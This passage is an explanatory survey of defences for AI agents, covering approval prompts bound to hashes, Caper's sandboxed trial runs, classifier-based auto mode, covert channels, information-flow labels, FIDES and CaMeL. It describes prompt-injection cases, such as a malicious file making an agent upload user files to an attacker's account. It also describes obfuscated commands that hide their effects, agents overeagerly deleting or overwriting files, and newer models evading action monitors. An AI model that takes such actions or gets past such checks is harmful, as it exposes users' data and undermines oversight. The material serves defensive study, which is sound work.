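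The Bybit theft shows why binding an approval to a specific action isn't enough. The signatures were valid for the transaction that ran, but the display misrepresented it, so the signers approved a transaction they didn't know about.

No analyser can fully meet the second condition, because some programs resist analysis. Weng therefore only requires the mediator to show every relevant fact that its analyser can establish, and to label the action "uninspectable" or high-risk if the analyser can't classify it. The aim is that the approver never sees a dangerous action presented as safe.

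### From a command to a verdict

Suppose an agent asks to run greet.sh, and this time the script contains the greeting in base64, with an instruction to decode it and run the result. A mediator built to Weng's design would handle the request in four steps:

1. It opens greet.sh and reads the script.
2. It removes any filler and decodes the text, repeating this if there are more layers, until it reaches `echo hello`. It also replaces variables with their values where it can.
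3. It looks for dangerous effects. If it finds none and can account for everything the script does, it lets the action through without a prompt. Otherwise it shows the danger or the word "uninspectable".
4. If a person has to approve the action, it ties the approval to a hash of that action.

In the third step, the mediator treats a lack of evidence as a reason to ask. A script passes only if it keeps to a limited set of operations. If it can start other programs, use the network or create new code while running, the mediator must either identify the danger or mark the script uninspectable. The mediator also flags any script it can't open, which a checker that only searched for known dangers would let through.

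The fourth step works because even a small change to the data produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common method that produces 64 digits and letters, the hash of `hello` begins `2cf24dba` and the hash of `Hello` begins `185f8db3`. The mediator stores the hash of the approved action, recomputes it just before the action runs, and blocks the action if the two hashes differ. Weng tried to swap the action after approval in three test cases, and the prototype blocked all three.

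The hash has to cover everything that determines what will run. If it covered only the command `bash greet.sh`, someone could rewrite the script after approval without changing the hash. Including the script's contents would prevent this, though the script might run other files.

### Results on abusive and everyday commands

Weng tested the prototype on the collections of abusive and everyday commands introduced earlier, which other people had written for other purposes.

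| Verdict | 1,330 abuses | 28,798 everyday commands |
|---|---|---|
| Specific danger found | 405 (30.5%) | 8.9% |
| Uninspectable | 792 (59.5%) | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 133 (10.0%) | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but about two-thirds of those flags were "uninspectable", a label that was even more common among the everyday commands. A flag for a specific danger was better evidence of abuse, because it appeared about 3.4 times as often among the abuses as among the everyday commands.

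The prototype would have interrupted the user for 90.0% of the abuses and 95.9% of the everyday commands. Interrupting at random 90% of the time would have caught as many abuses with fewer interruptions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the everyday collection covers 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while the abuses involve only 478. In real work, an agent uses a few common tools repeatedly, so the share of uninspectable commands in a normal session could be much lower than 87%, but Weng didn't measure it.

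The 133 silent passes also varied in importance:

- 85 wrote to temporary folders.
- 19 wrote project files that would become dangerous only when a later step used them.
- 8 did something simple, such as creating a folder.
- 21 used features of trusted tools that the analyser didn't recognise as dangerous.

The prototype is supposed to catch the 19 commands in the second group at the later step, using its provenance records, but these tests of single commands didn't test its use of those records.

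Weng also wrote a smaller set of 22 malicious test cases. The prototype explained 17 and marked the other five uninspectable. Weng warns against relying on this result because the same person designed the tests and the tool. An earlier version also got a perfect score on its own tests but let common abuses through.

### The list of trusted tools

All 133 silent passes went through tools on the prototype's trust list. The prototype can skip a prompt when a tool on the list seems to be doing something harmless. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more opportunities for abuse.

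In Weng's figures, 83.4% of everyday commands were uninspectable only because of the list. Trusting every tool behind those commands could reduce the uninspectable share from 87.0% to about 3.6%. However, some of the 792 abuses that the prototype had marked uninspectable would then pass silently, unless the analyser could recognise the danger in them. Removing every tool from the list would allow almost no silent passes, but people would be prompted for nearly everything and would soon pay less attention to the prompts.

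A list of trusted command-line tools carries more risk than a bank customer's list of trusted payees. A payment to a trusted landlord can only go to the landlord, but a trusted tool may be able to read, overwrite or send many different files. A more precise list could allow a tool only for a particular use, such as reading files inside the project, but someone would have to write and maintain those rules for thousands of tools.

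Better analysis can reduce silent passes without removing tools from the list. Weng added rules for commands that write outside the agent's workspace, checked for any tool reading passwords, and analysed commands nested inside other commands. These changes reduced silent passes on the abuses from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng expects this work to continue indefinitely.

### What Weng assumed and what others have built

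The prototype contains about 500 lines of Python that analyse a command, create the prompt text and check the hash. Weng assumed the rest of the system. The mediator has to see every important action, which requires a sandbox that stops the agent from reaching files or the network by another route. An agent with such a route could avoid the approval check, even if the prompt was accurate and the hash matched. The tests used recorded commands and a simple program in place of a live agent.

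Weng also assumed that a trusted path exists, but one may be difficult to build for coding agents that run in a terminal. The agent's output and the approval prompt appear in the same window, so the user may not be able to tell which program wrote a line. Weng considers the path weakest in a terminal on a shared computer and strongest on a separate channel, such as another device.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built these missing parts for an agent that uses a web browser. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. The browser shows them in its own interface, which web pages can't alter. Just before sending the form, the browser checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved.

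The researchers tested 13 kinds of attack and 11 legitimate tasks on several AI models.

| What the approver saw | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 78% | 80% |
| A summary based on the page's own labels | 72% | 77% |
| The real action, in the browser's own interface | 0% | 78% |

The summary barely helped, because its text came from the pages designed to deceive the agent. But the approver in these tests was a program that refused every action the browser marked as high-risk, so the 0% attack success rate shows that the browser marked the attacks correctly, not that people would have refused them. Agents attempted the harmful action in 76% of the attacks, so if real users had approved a third of those attempts, about a quarter of the attacks would have succeeded.

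The browser's final check is also looser than Weng's hash. A hash changes if anything in the action changes, so even a harmless change to a timestamp can cause a false block. Irshad and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the details they consider important and ignoring differences such as capital letters. However, a change to a detail outside the comparison could go unnoticed, such as a new delivery address on a book order when the amount and the shop stay the same.

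### Fidelity and comprehension

Even a complete version of Weng's system would guarantee only that the prompt was accurate or that it disclosed what the mediator couldn't establish. Weng explicitly leaves open whether people would understand the prompt, and didn't test it with users. Irshad and colleagues also call for a study with real users.

Approvers will probably misjudge some actions even when they see exactly what will run. The players in Wauters' game saw the real commands and still missed a third of the harmful ones. An approver may see a server's true address without knowing who runs it. A decoded command can also be accurate but too long to read.

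A trustworthy display could even make some people less careful. *Digital Dotted Lines* (2024) describes a test of software for signing documents with a digital identity. Users trusted signatures they shouldn't have, such as ones made with personal data unrelated to the document. The paper suggests avoiding tick marks and the word "valid", because users tended to think they meant the document was trustworthy. Similarly, an approver might think a prompt marked "verified" means that the command is safe, when the label means only that the prompt describes the command correctly.

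How accurate information is arranged also matters. Hossain and colleagues compared a full log with a display that organised the same evidence around the consequence of the pending action. People who used the second display understood the action better and decided faster. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, although the study was too small to establish how large that difference was.

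## Showing the approver what the action does

A prompt can show exactly what will run and still leave the approver unable to judge it. The command `make clean` is unencoded and commonly used to delete the files that a build leaves behind, but what it deletes depends on the project. The program `make` looks up "clean" in a file called the Makefile and follows the instructions there. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues compare two projects in which an agent proposes this command. One project's Makefile deletes only the build folder, which the computer can recreate, while the other's deletes the source code and the project's recorded history.

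Adding the Makefile to the prompt would settle this case, but a Makefile can call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that nobody can easily read. Even a full list of the deleted files wouldn't always be enough, because whether deleting them is part of the task or a serious mistake depends on the project. The approver has to know what the command will change in this project and whether the user asked for that change.

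### Caper's trial run

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that answers the first question by running the command and recording what happens. For `make clean`, it would work like this:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
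3. It condenses the record into a short effects report.
4. A model approver reads the user's task, the session so far, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows it, Caper keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that it can try something safer.

Caper doesn't rerun a command after the approver allows it, so the user gets the same file changes that the approver saw. Weng's prototype needs a hash to ensure that nobody swaps the action after approval, but in Caper the action has already happened by then.

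The effects report is useful because the full record is far too long to review. In one test, the median record was 62.5 kilobytes per command, most of it routine activity such as loading standard software, while the median report was 0.9 kilobytes. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to contact a server, printed output and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. For each connection attempt, it lists the files the same process had already read, since the process may have been trying to send their contents. It also counts what it leaves out.

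In one run, an agent started a script that was supposed to check which other software a project needed. According to the report, the script read the file containing the project's passwords and then tried to reach outside servers, but the container prevented it. The approver blocked the script, although neither the user's request nor the command hinted at what it did.

### Tests on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

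Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. One was the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. Each SABER task is an ordinary development request that causes harm, such as a leaked password or a weakened security check, if the agent carries it out naively.

The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is built from projects that had been used to test the YoloFS staging system. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request, files and command, in which the tool does only the requested job, so blocking it is a false block.

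| Approval system | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three guard models | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
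| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and approving model. Harm on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when Caper's check replaced auto mode's. The improvement was smaller on SABER, where the danger is more often visible in the command.

More YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm with one guard model than with no approval. The model blocked 39% of the commands it checked, but it blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks. It may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

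YoloFS did worse than Caper partly because it relies on the agent to notice the damage. Agents undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those tasks ended in harm, compared with 33 of the other 36. But the test leaves out half of YoloFS's design, because it scores the files before the user's final review. That review would help less on SABER, because some of the harm there is leaked data.

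Caper's low false-block rate of 1.0% counts only the command that starts the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so it must have interrupted at least five of the harmless twins, perhaps with good reason. On SABER it blocked 23.7% of all commands, but SABER has no harmless twins, so we can't tell how many of those blocks were necessary. Agents safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approver, so some of the extra safety meant leaving work unfinished.

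### How much evidence is enough

Wu and colleagues also kept the model fixed and varied what Caper's approver could see on YoloFS-Ext. The results are the best available evidence on how much a rendering has to contain.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
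| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the changed lines in files | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| The command alone and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Giving the approver the full dialogue made it more cautious but no better at recognising harmless commands. It prevented more harm but also blocked more of the harmless twins. One would expect this if the dialogue contains reasons for suspicion but nothing that distinguishes a dangerous tool from its twin.

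To predict the effects, a model read the command and up to 16 files the command referred to, then described what would happen. This prevented at least as much harm as observation did, though the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Wu and colleagues think a prediction leaves the approver unsure. With an observed report, the approver could see that the other files were intact.

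The difference would be large in ordinary work. If 9,990 of an agent's 10,000 actions were safe, as in the worked example, an approver that blocked 61.8% of the safe actions would stop about 6,170 of them. One that blocked 1% would stop about 100. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks, so it would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions. With about 100 safe actions also blocked, roughly one block in 13 would stop a harmful action. Everyday commands may be easier or harder to judge than these twins.

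Showing the changed lines helped only when a tool overwrote a file. Without them, the number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from three to ten, while the number for deletions went from five to four. A list of affected files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwritten file only as a change in size, which legitimate edits also cause. A prompt for people could list deleted files and show the actual changes for edits.

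Surprisingly, the approver did best when it saw neither the user's request nor the session, as the last row of the table shows. Anthropic similarly found that its model approver did worse when it saw the agent's messages and tool output. However, every dangerous tool in YoloFS-Ext damages a file unrelated to the request, so an approver can often recognise the harm without knowing what the user wanted. Without knowing that, it couldn't judge a deletion that is right in one project and wrong in another. The results therefore support leaving out the agent's prose more than they support leaving out the user's instructions.

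A weaker approving model benefited less from the evidence. Showing it the observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%. It had been blocking dangerous and harmless commands for much the same reasons, and the report made it more likely to approve both. Hurried people might react the same way to a report that looks thorough.

### Scripts, Makefiles and compiled programs

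YoloFS-Ext packages the same harmful behaviour in four ways: a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a Makefile that calls a chain of two scripts, and a compiled program whose source code is missing. Each cell in the table below gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm, then the share of matching harmless tasks that were blocked.

| Where the harmful code was | Dialogue only | With predicted effects | With observed effects |
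|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 11.5% / 65.4% | 3.8% / 46.2% | 3.8% / 0% |
| Makefile and script | 26.9% / 50.0% | 3.8% / 57.7% | 7.7% / 0% |
| Makefile and chain of scripts | 26.9% / 50.0% | 7.7% / 46.2% | 15.4% / 0% |
| Compiled program | 4.2% / 83.3% | 0% / 100% | 4.2% / 4.2% |

The first row shows the limits of decoding most clearly. The predicting model could read these short scripts in full, yet the approver still blocked nearly half of the harmless ones. Results were worse for compiled programs, which the model couldn't read at all. The approver blocked every one, which prevented all the harm but also stopped every harmless program. When the approver saw observed effects instead of predicted ones, it blocked one of the 24 harmless compiled programs.

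Observation works on compiled programs because a deleted file looks the same whatever deleted it. In one task, a compiled tool copied a website to a test folder and also replaced a source file with a short comment. Auto mode let the tool run. Caper's report showed the replaced line, the approver blocked the tool, and the agent then copied the files itself.

When the approver saw only the command, it seems to have judged it by how it looked. It blocked every harmless script and compiled program, which the agent started with `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only three of the 52 harmless commands that the agent ran through a Makefile with `make go`. Developers routinely type `make`, much as they type `npm run`, and the most often missed command in Wauters' game began with `npm run`.

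Each row contains only 24 or 26 dangerous tasks, so the difference between 7.7% and 15.4% in the last column is two tasks. That is too few to conclude that long chains of scripts are harder for Caper.

### What one trial run can miss

Like a staging area, Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so its container has no network access. The approver sees that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have replied or what the command would have done next. Even a harmless package download fails in the trial. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to approved sites, or using a stand-in server that records each request and returns a placeholder.

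Caper also covers only shell commands. It leaves file edits to the agent's client, on the grounds that an edit already shows what it changes. If an agent edits a build script and later runs it, Caper observes the effects of that run. If the edit itself does the damage, for example by overwriting a settings file, the approver has only the text of the edit call to judge by.

The report describes a single run, and a program could behave differently on another day or another computer. The approver is therefore instructed not to treat a lack of observed network activity as proof of safety. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to get around it, so the results are best read as evidence about mistakes and ready-made traps.

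The tests are limited because each system attempted each task only once, and nearly all the systems used the same agent model. YoloFS-Ext is also based on only 13 small projects. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding that the rules marked some harmless runs as harmful. Under the original rules, Caper still had the lowest rate of harm, at 9.0%, and auto mode had the lowest among the other systems, at 16.0%.

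Caper's container adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the model approver typically takes another three seconds. The agent and the approver together cost about two cents per SABER task. This is far less than it costs to have a model work out what an obfuscated program does from its code, because the approver can see which files the program deleted without understanding the program.

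### What auto mode catches and misses

Auto mode's results in these tests may differ from those of the product Anthropic sells, because the researchers ran its checking model on GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic has published its own measurements. It says that reading files, searching and editing inside the project need no check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information for longer before deciding.

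| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite a bit higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

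These failures differ from those in YoloFS-Ext, where the text didn't reveal the danger. A trial run would show the classifier which files disappear, but not whether the user meant "clean up" to include them. A person who remembers giving the instruction has an advantage here, if they read the prompt.

Anthropic's August figures are better. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the tester blocked one that auto mode had approved in six. After work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, down from 12%. Part of the improvement came from giving the classifier facts about the project. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information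 about which changes the user hasn't yet saved to the project's history, which is a small step towards judging a command by its effects.

Monitors that see only actions may become less reliable as agents improve. In a simulated test, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier models did, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

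### Displays made for people

All of Caper's results concern model approvers, but people do want to see an action's effects before they approve it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants mostly understood agents through what they could observe, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened behind the scenes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clearer what an action will do and whether the user can undo it.

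Almost all the students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) were unhappy when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. An email is simple to preview because its text is most of the effect. In a task with many steps, each preview may depend on the previous step's result, and the paper notes that the agent might have to run steps in advance to produce one. Caper does this for shell commands.

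Researchers have built several displays of what an agent has changed, but most of their studies didn't ask anyone to catch a harmful action.

| Display | Where its information comes from | When people see it | What the user study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasoi | The coding agent | After an edit | Interviews and ratings |
| Vibe-GUIDE | A separate model that reads the project | During and after edits | Understanding, task performance, workload and trust |
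| Consequence statement | A trusted record of the agent's calls | Before the action | Approvals of safe and unsafe actions |

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that draws a map of a program's parts and marks what the agent added, changed or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and saw on the map that the agent had removed a warning sound. Another had asked for the code to be split into modules but saw no new modules on the map, then ran the program and found it was broken.

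Ten of the 12 participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, and two said it increased their trust in the agent. That is a good result if the confidence is justified, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many bad changes people missed. The coding agent produces the maps as well as the plain-English descriptions, so if it misunderstood its own edit, both could contain the same mistake.

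Maps and line-by-line comparisons of code can miss some of an action's effects too, because, as the other Wu and colleagues point out in their study of developers, those effects may never appear in the resulting code. If an agent sent a password to a server while fixing a bug, the finished program could show no sign of it.

In a controlled comparison in *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), eight developers worked with a live diagram of the project next to the chat, and eight had only the chat. Both groups finished every task and had similar main scores on a test of how well they understood the project. Those with the diagram reported more mental demand, less effort and less trust in the agent. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a very large difference in understanding.

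Hossain and colleagues ran the closest human counterpart to Caper's experiment. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal. Their display includes a quote of the user's restriction and, above the buttons, a notice that the attachment contains material from the raw rows. The display doesn't indicate that this breaks the rule, so the approver still has to judge whether it does.

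People approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this consequence statement and 32.5% with a log that listed the same facts in chronological order. They refused slightly more safe requests with the statement (14.2%) than with the log (12.5%). The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the statement, about five seconds less than with the log. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

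Adding facts reduced unsafe approvals more than rearranging the log did. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with a short description to 32.5% with the full log. Similarly, in Caper's tests, the approver's errors fell most when it got information that the command didn't contain. The statement didn't help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps, and people approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either display.

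The statements in the study were always correct. In a separate test without people, the software that writes them found 89.2% of 120 violations, so an approver in real use would sometimes see no sign of a problem the display was supposed to reveal. The software reports missing evidence as "unknown", which at least separates those cases from the ones it has checked.

Nobody has yet shown Caper's reports to human approvers. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, or about 150 words, and would take a little over half a minute to read, roughly as long as people spent on the consequence statement. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds per decision. Caper's approver made about ten decisions per SABER task, so a person in its place would spend about six minutes reading for each task.

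## Limits that work without reading the payload

Suppose an agent has to send an encrypted archive to a company's accountant. The approver can't read it, and a trial run like Caper's would show only that the agent tried to send something. But the approver can still ask which files the agent had read, where the archive is going and how large it is. Limits based on these facts work the same way on plain text, base64 and encrypted data.

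### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program to process private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. A miscalculation gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson divided the possible leaks into three groups.

| Channel | Example | Remedy |
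|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program's owner can open later | Control access to everything the program can write |
| Legitimate | The bill, which the owner has to receive | Restrict the bill's form, or let the customer determine it |
| Covert | The program's effect on the computer's speed | Control how the program uses the computer, or limit the channel's capacity |

Lampson defines a covert channel as a route that nobody intended for carrying information. An agent's emails are therefore a legitimate channel even if they contain hidden messages, like the bill a computing service issues in his example.

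A program that can't call any other program can't leak anything, but it also can't do much. Controlling every covert channel is possible in principle, but the operating system might have to slow the program down or create dummy activity to disguise what the program is doing. For customers who can accept a small leak, Lampson suggested limiting how much information each channel can carry, with less overhead.

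Security standards adopted this idea. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers, explains that narrowing a covert channel often slows the system for everyone. It calls a channel "high" capacity if it carries more than 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and considers less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It says systems should, where possible, be able to log the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. A more recent US government control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, tells organisations to estimate each covert channel's maximum capacity, and an optional addition tells them to reduce it to a value they choose.

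These rates were meant for systems holding large amounts of classified data. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes.

### Labels that survive encoding

Information-flow control attaches a label to data and copies the label to anything made from that data. Suppose that only Ana and Ben may read a file of salaries:

1. The agent reads the file, and software outside the agent labels the contents "Ana, Ben".
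2. The agent encodes the contents in base64. The new string gets the same label.
3. The agent splits the string into three pieces, and each piece gets the label too.
4. The agent asks to email one piece to Ben. He is on the label, so the software allows it.
5. The agent asks to email the same piece to an outsider, and the software blocks it.

If the agent combines the salaries, which only Ana and Ben may read, with a document that only Ben and Chloe may read, the result gets the label {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}. The software can compute this label without decoding either source. Combining data can make a label stricter but never looser.

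It is hard to tell which parts of its input a language model used, so cautious systems treat all of it as used. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), if the agent's working memory contains even one sensitive record, the system labels the whole memory as sensitive and then checks the destination whenever the agent writes or shares data. The agent also must not be able to change the labels. *APPA* (2026) lets the model propose any action, but the model "cannot manufacture authorization".

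A tool's output has to carry the labels of everything the tool might have read, which is awkward for shell commands because they might have read any file on the computer. Without a sandbox to limit which files a command can read, the output of `echo hello` would be labeled as confidential as the most confidential file on the disk.

### FIDES

Most systems of this kind are designed to stop prompt injection, in which an email, web page or other outside text contains instructions that the agent then follows. They therefore also label data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, relies on two basic rules:

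- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it decided to do so on the basis of trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Almost any action an agent took after reading an untrusted email would break the first rule. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, which the agent can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. This is enough to forward three emails to a colleague. If the user wants a summary, a second model with no tools can write one and put it in another variable.

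Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The completion rates below are averages over the four kinds of task, measured without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

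The label checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks an ordinary agent completed. Hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule is meant to prevent. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES' lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

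FIDES tracks only direct flows of data. An observer might still learn something from the order of the agent's tool calls, and Costa and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing and network packet length. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described. Blocking leaks through the order of actions would practically mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

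### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, another system from 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent sees any outside data. One model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An email can change a value in the program but can't add a step. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and a rule for each tool then allows or denies the call.

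Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. Averaged over five models, it reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had switched off its data rules, so this result comes from the fixed plan alone. Much of the reduction came from two older models, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

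The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. One agent would put text from a website into a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. Lampson had anticipated a similar problem, and required any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined as well. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send outside data separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded, and completion fell by another 3.2 points.

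Few or no attacks succeeded in three other tests from 2026:

- *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tried newly written attacks, of which 17.5% succeeded against an undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL. With CaMeL, the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks.
- Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, keep labels between sessions, so a bank account number from Monday's invoice is still untrusted when the user asks the agent to pay on Tuesday. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut task completion from 53% to 29%.
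- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a system that enforces labels through a programming language's types. Both resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks, even with their policies off, so these attacks are now too easy to show which system is safer.

All of these tests involve outsiders trying to mislead an agent, so they don't measure how well labels stop an agent that is itself trying to leak data.

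### Label creep

Because labels only get stricter, sensitive labels can spread until the software blocks harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents sharing tasks of up to 20 actions (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer agents handled data just to pass it on. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread.

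Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, but it can create many more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections, while 20 have 190. No arrangement stopped label creep completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels.

A person can make some of these decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that ask for approval only when the label rules can't clear an action. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. The paper's own system, Prudentia, gives the agent the rules so that it can plan around them, and needed about 17.

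Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This works only if the user can read and judge the email. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on the assumption that people always answer correctly. They chose not to let users make private data generally shareable in the same way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation.

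### Tools with narrow arguments

A tool can also limit how much information an agent can send by accepting only certain values, such as a date or an item from a list. Suppose a room-booking tool offers five days, eight times and ten rooms. That makes 5 × 8 × 10 = 400 possible bookings, so each booking can carry at most log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits. An agent would need at least 30 bookings to leak a 256-bit key, and someone would probably notice that many. If the tool also had a free-text field for notes, the whole key would fit in one booking as 44 characters of base64.

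Lampson made the same point about the bill, estimating that restricting its form would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

Narrow types can also protect the agent from its input. FIDES can have its second model answer a question such as "Do any of these emails ask for a meeting?" with only yes or no. A malicious email can then influence the agent's decision only through that one-bit answer, while a free-text answer could contain new instructions. Costa and colleagues didn't test this feature, so they don't report how much it helps.

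Restricting a tool's argument to a few values limits how much information it can carry, but not how much damage the call can do. Choosing which of ten projects to delete takes only about 3.3 bits.

### Restricting destinations

Many agents run with network access blocked by default, except to sites on an allowlist. Nobody needs to inspect data bound for other sites, because it is blocked from leaving. But an approved site may let its users do more than whoever wrote the list intended.

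Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to function, so their address was on its list of allowed addresses. A security report described a malicious file that made the agent upload the user's files to those servers, but into an attacker's account. The upload went through because the address was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as granting the agent everything it can do at that site. The company fixed the problem by also checking that each request uses the credentials issued for that session.

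A web address can leak data too, because the site receives the whole address and may log it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough, since some trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A short list would also cause so many warnings that people might click through them.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. A separate program indexes the web without access to users' conversations. The agent can automatically open any address in that index; otherwise, it has to try another site or the user gets a warning. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it, so the software doesn't have to decode any long strings in the address. The agent's choice of page could still carry a few bits of information, and the rule doesn't make the page's content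 safe.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes two responses when an agent is about to send an outsider information it learned in the conversation. The software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

### Limits on outgoing volume

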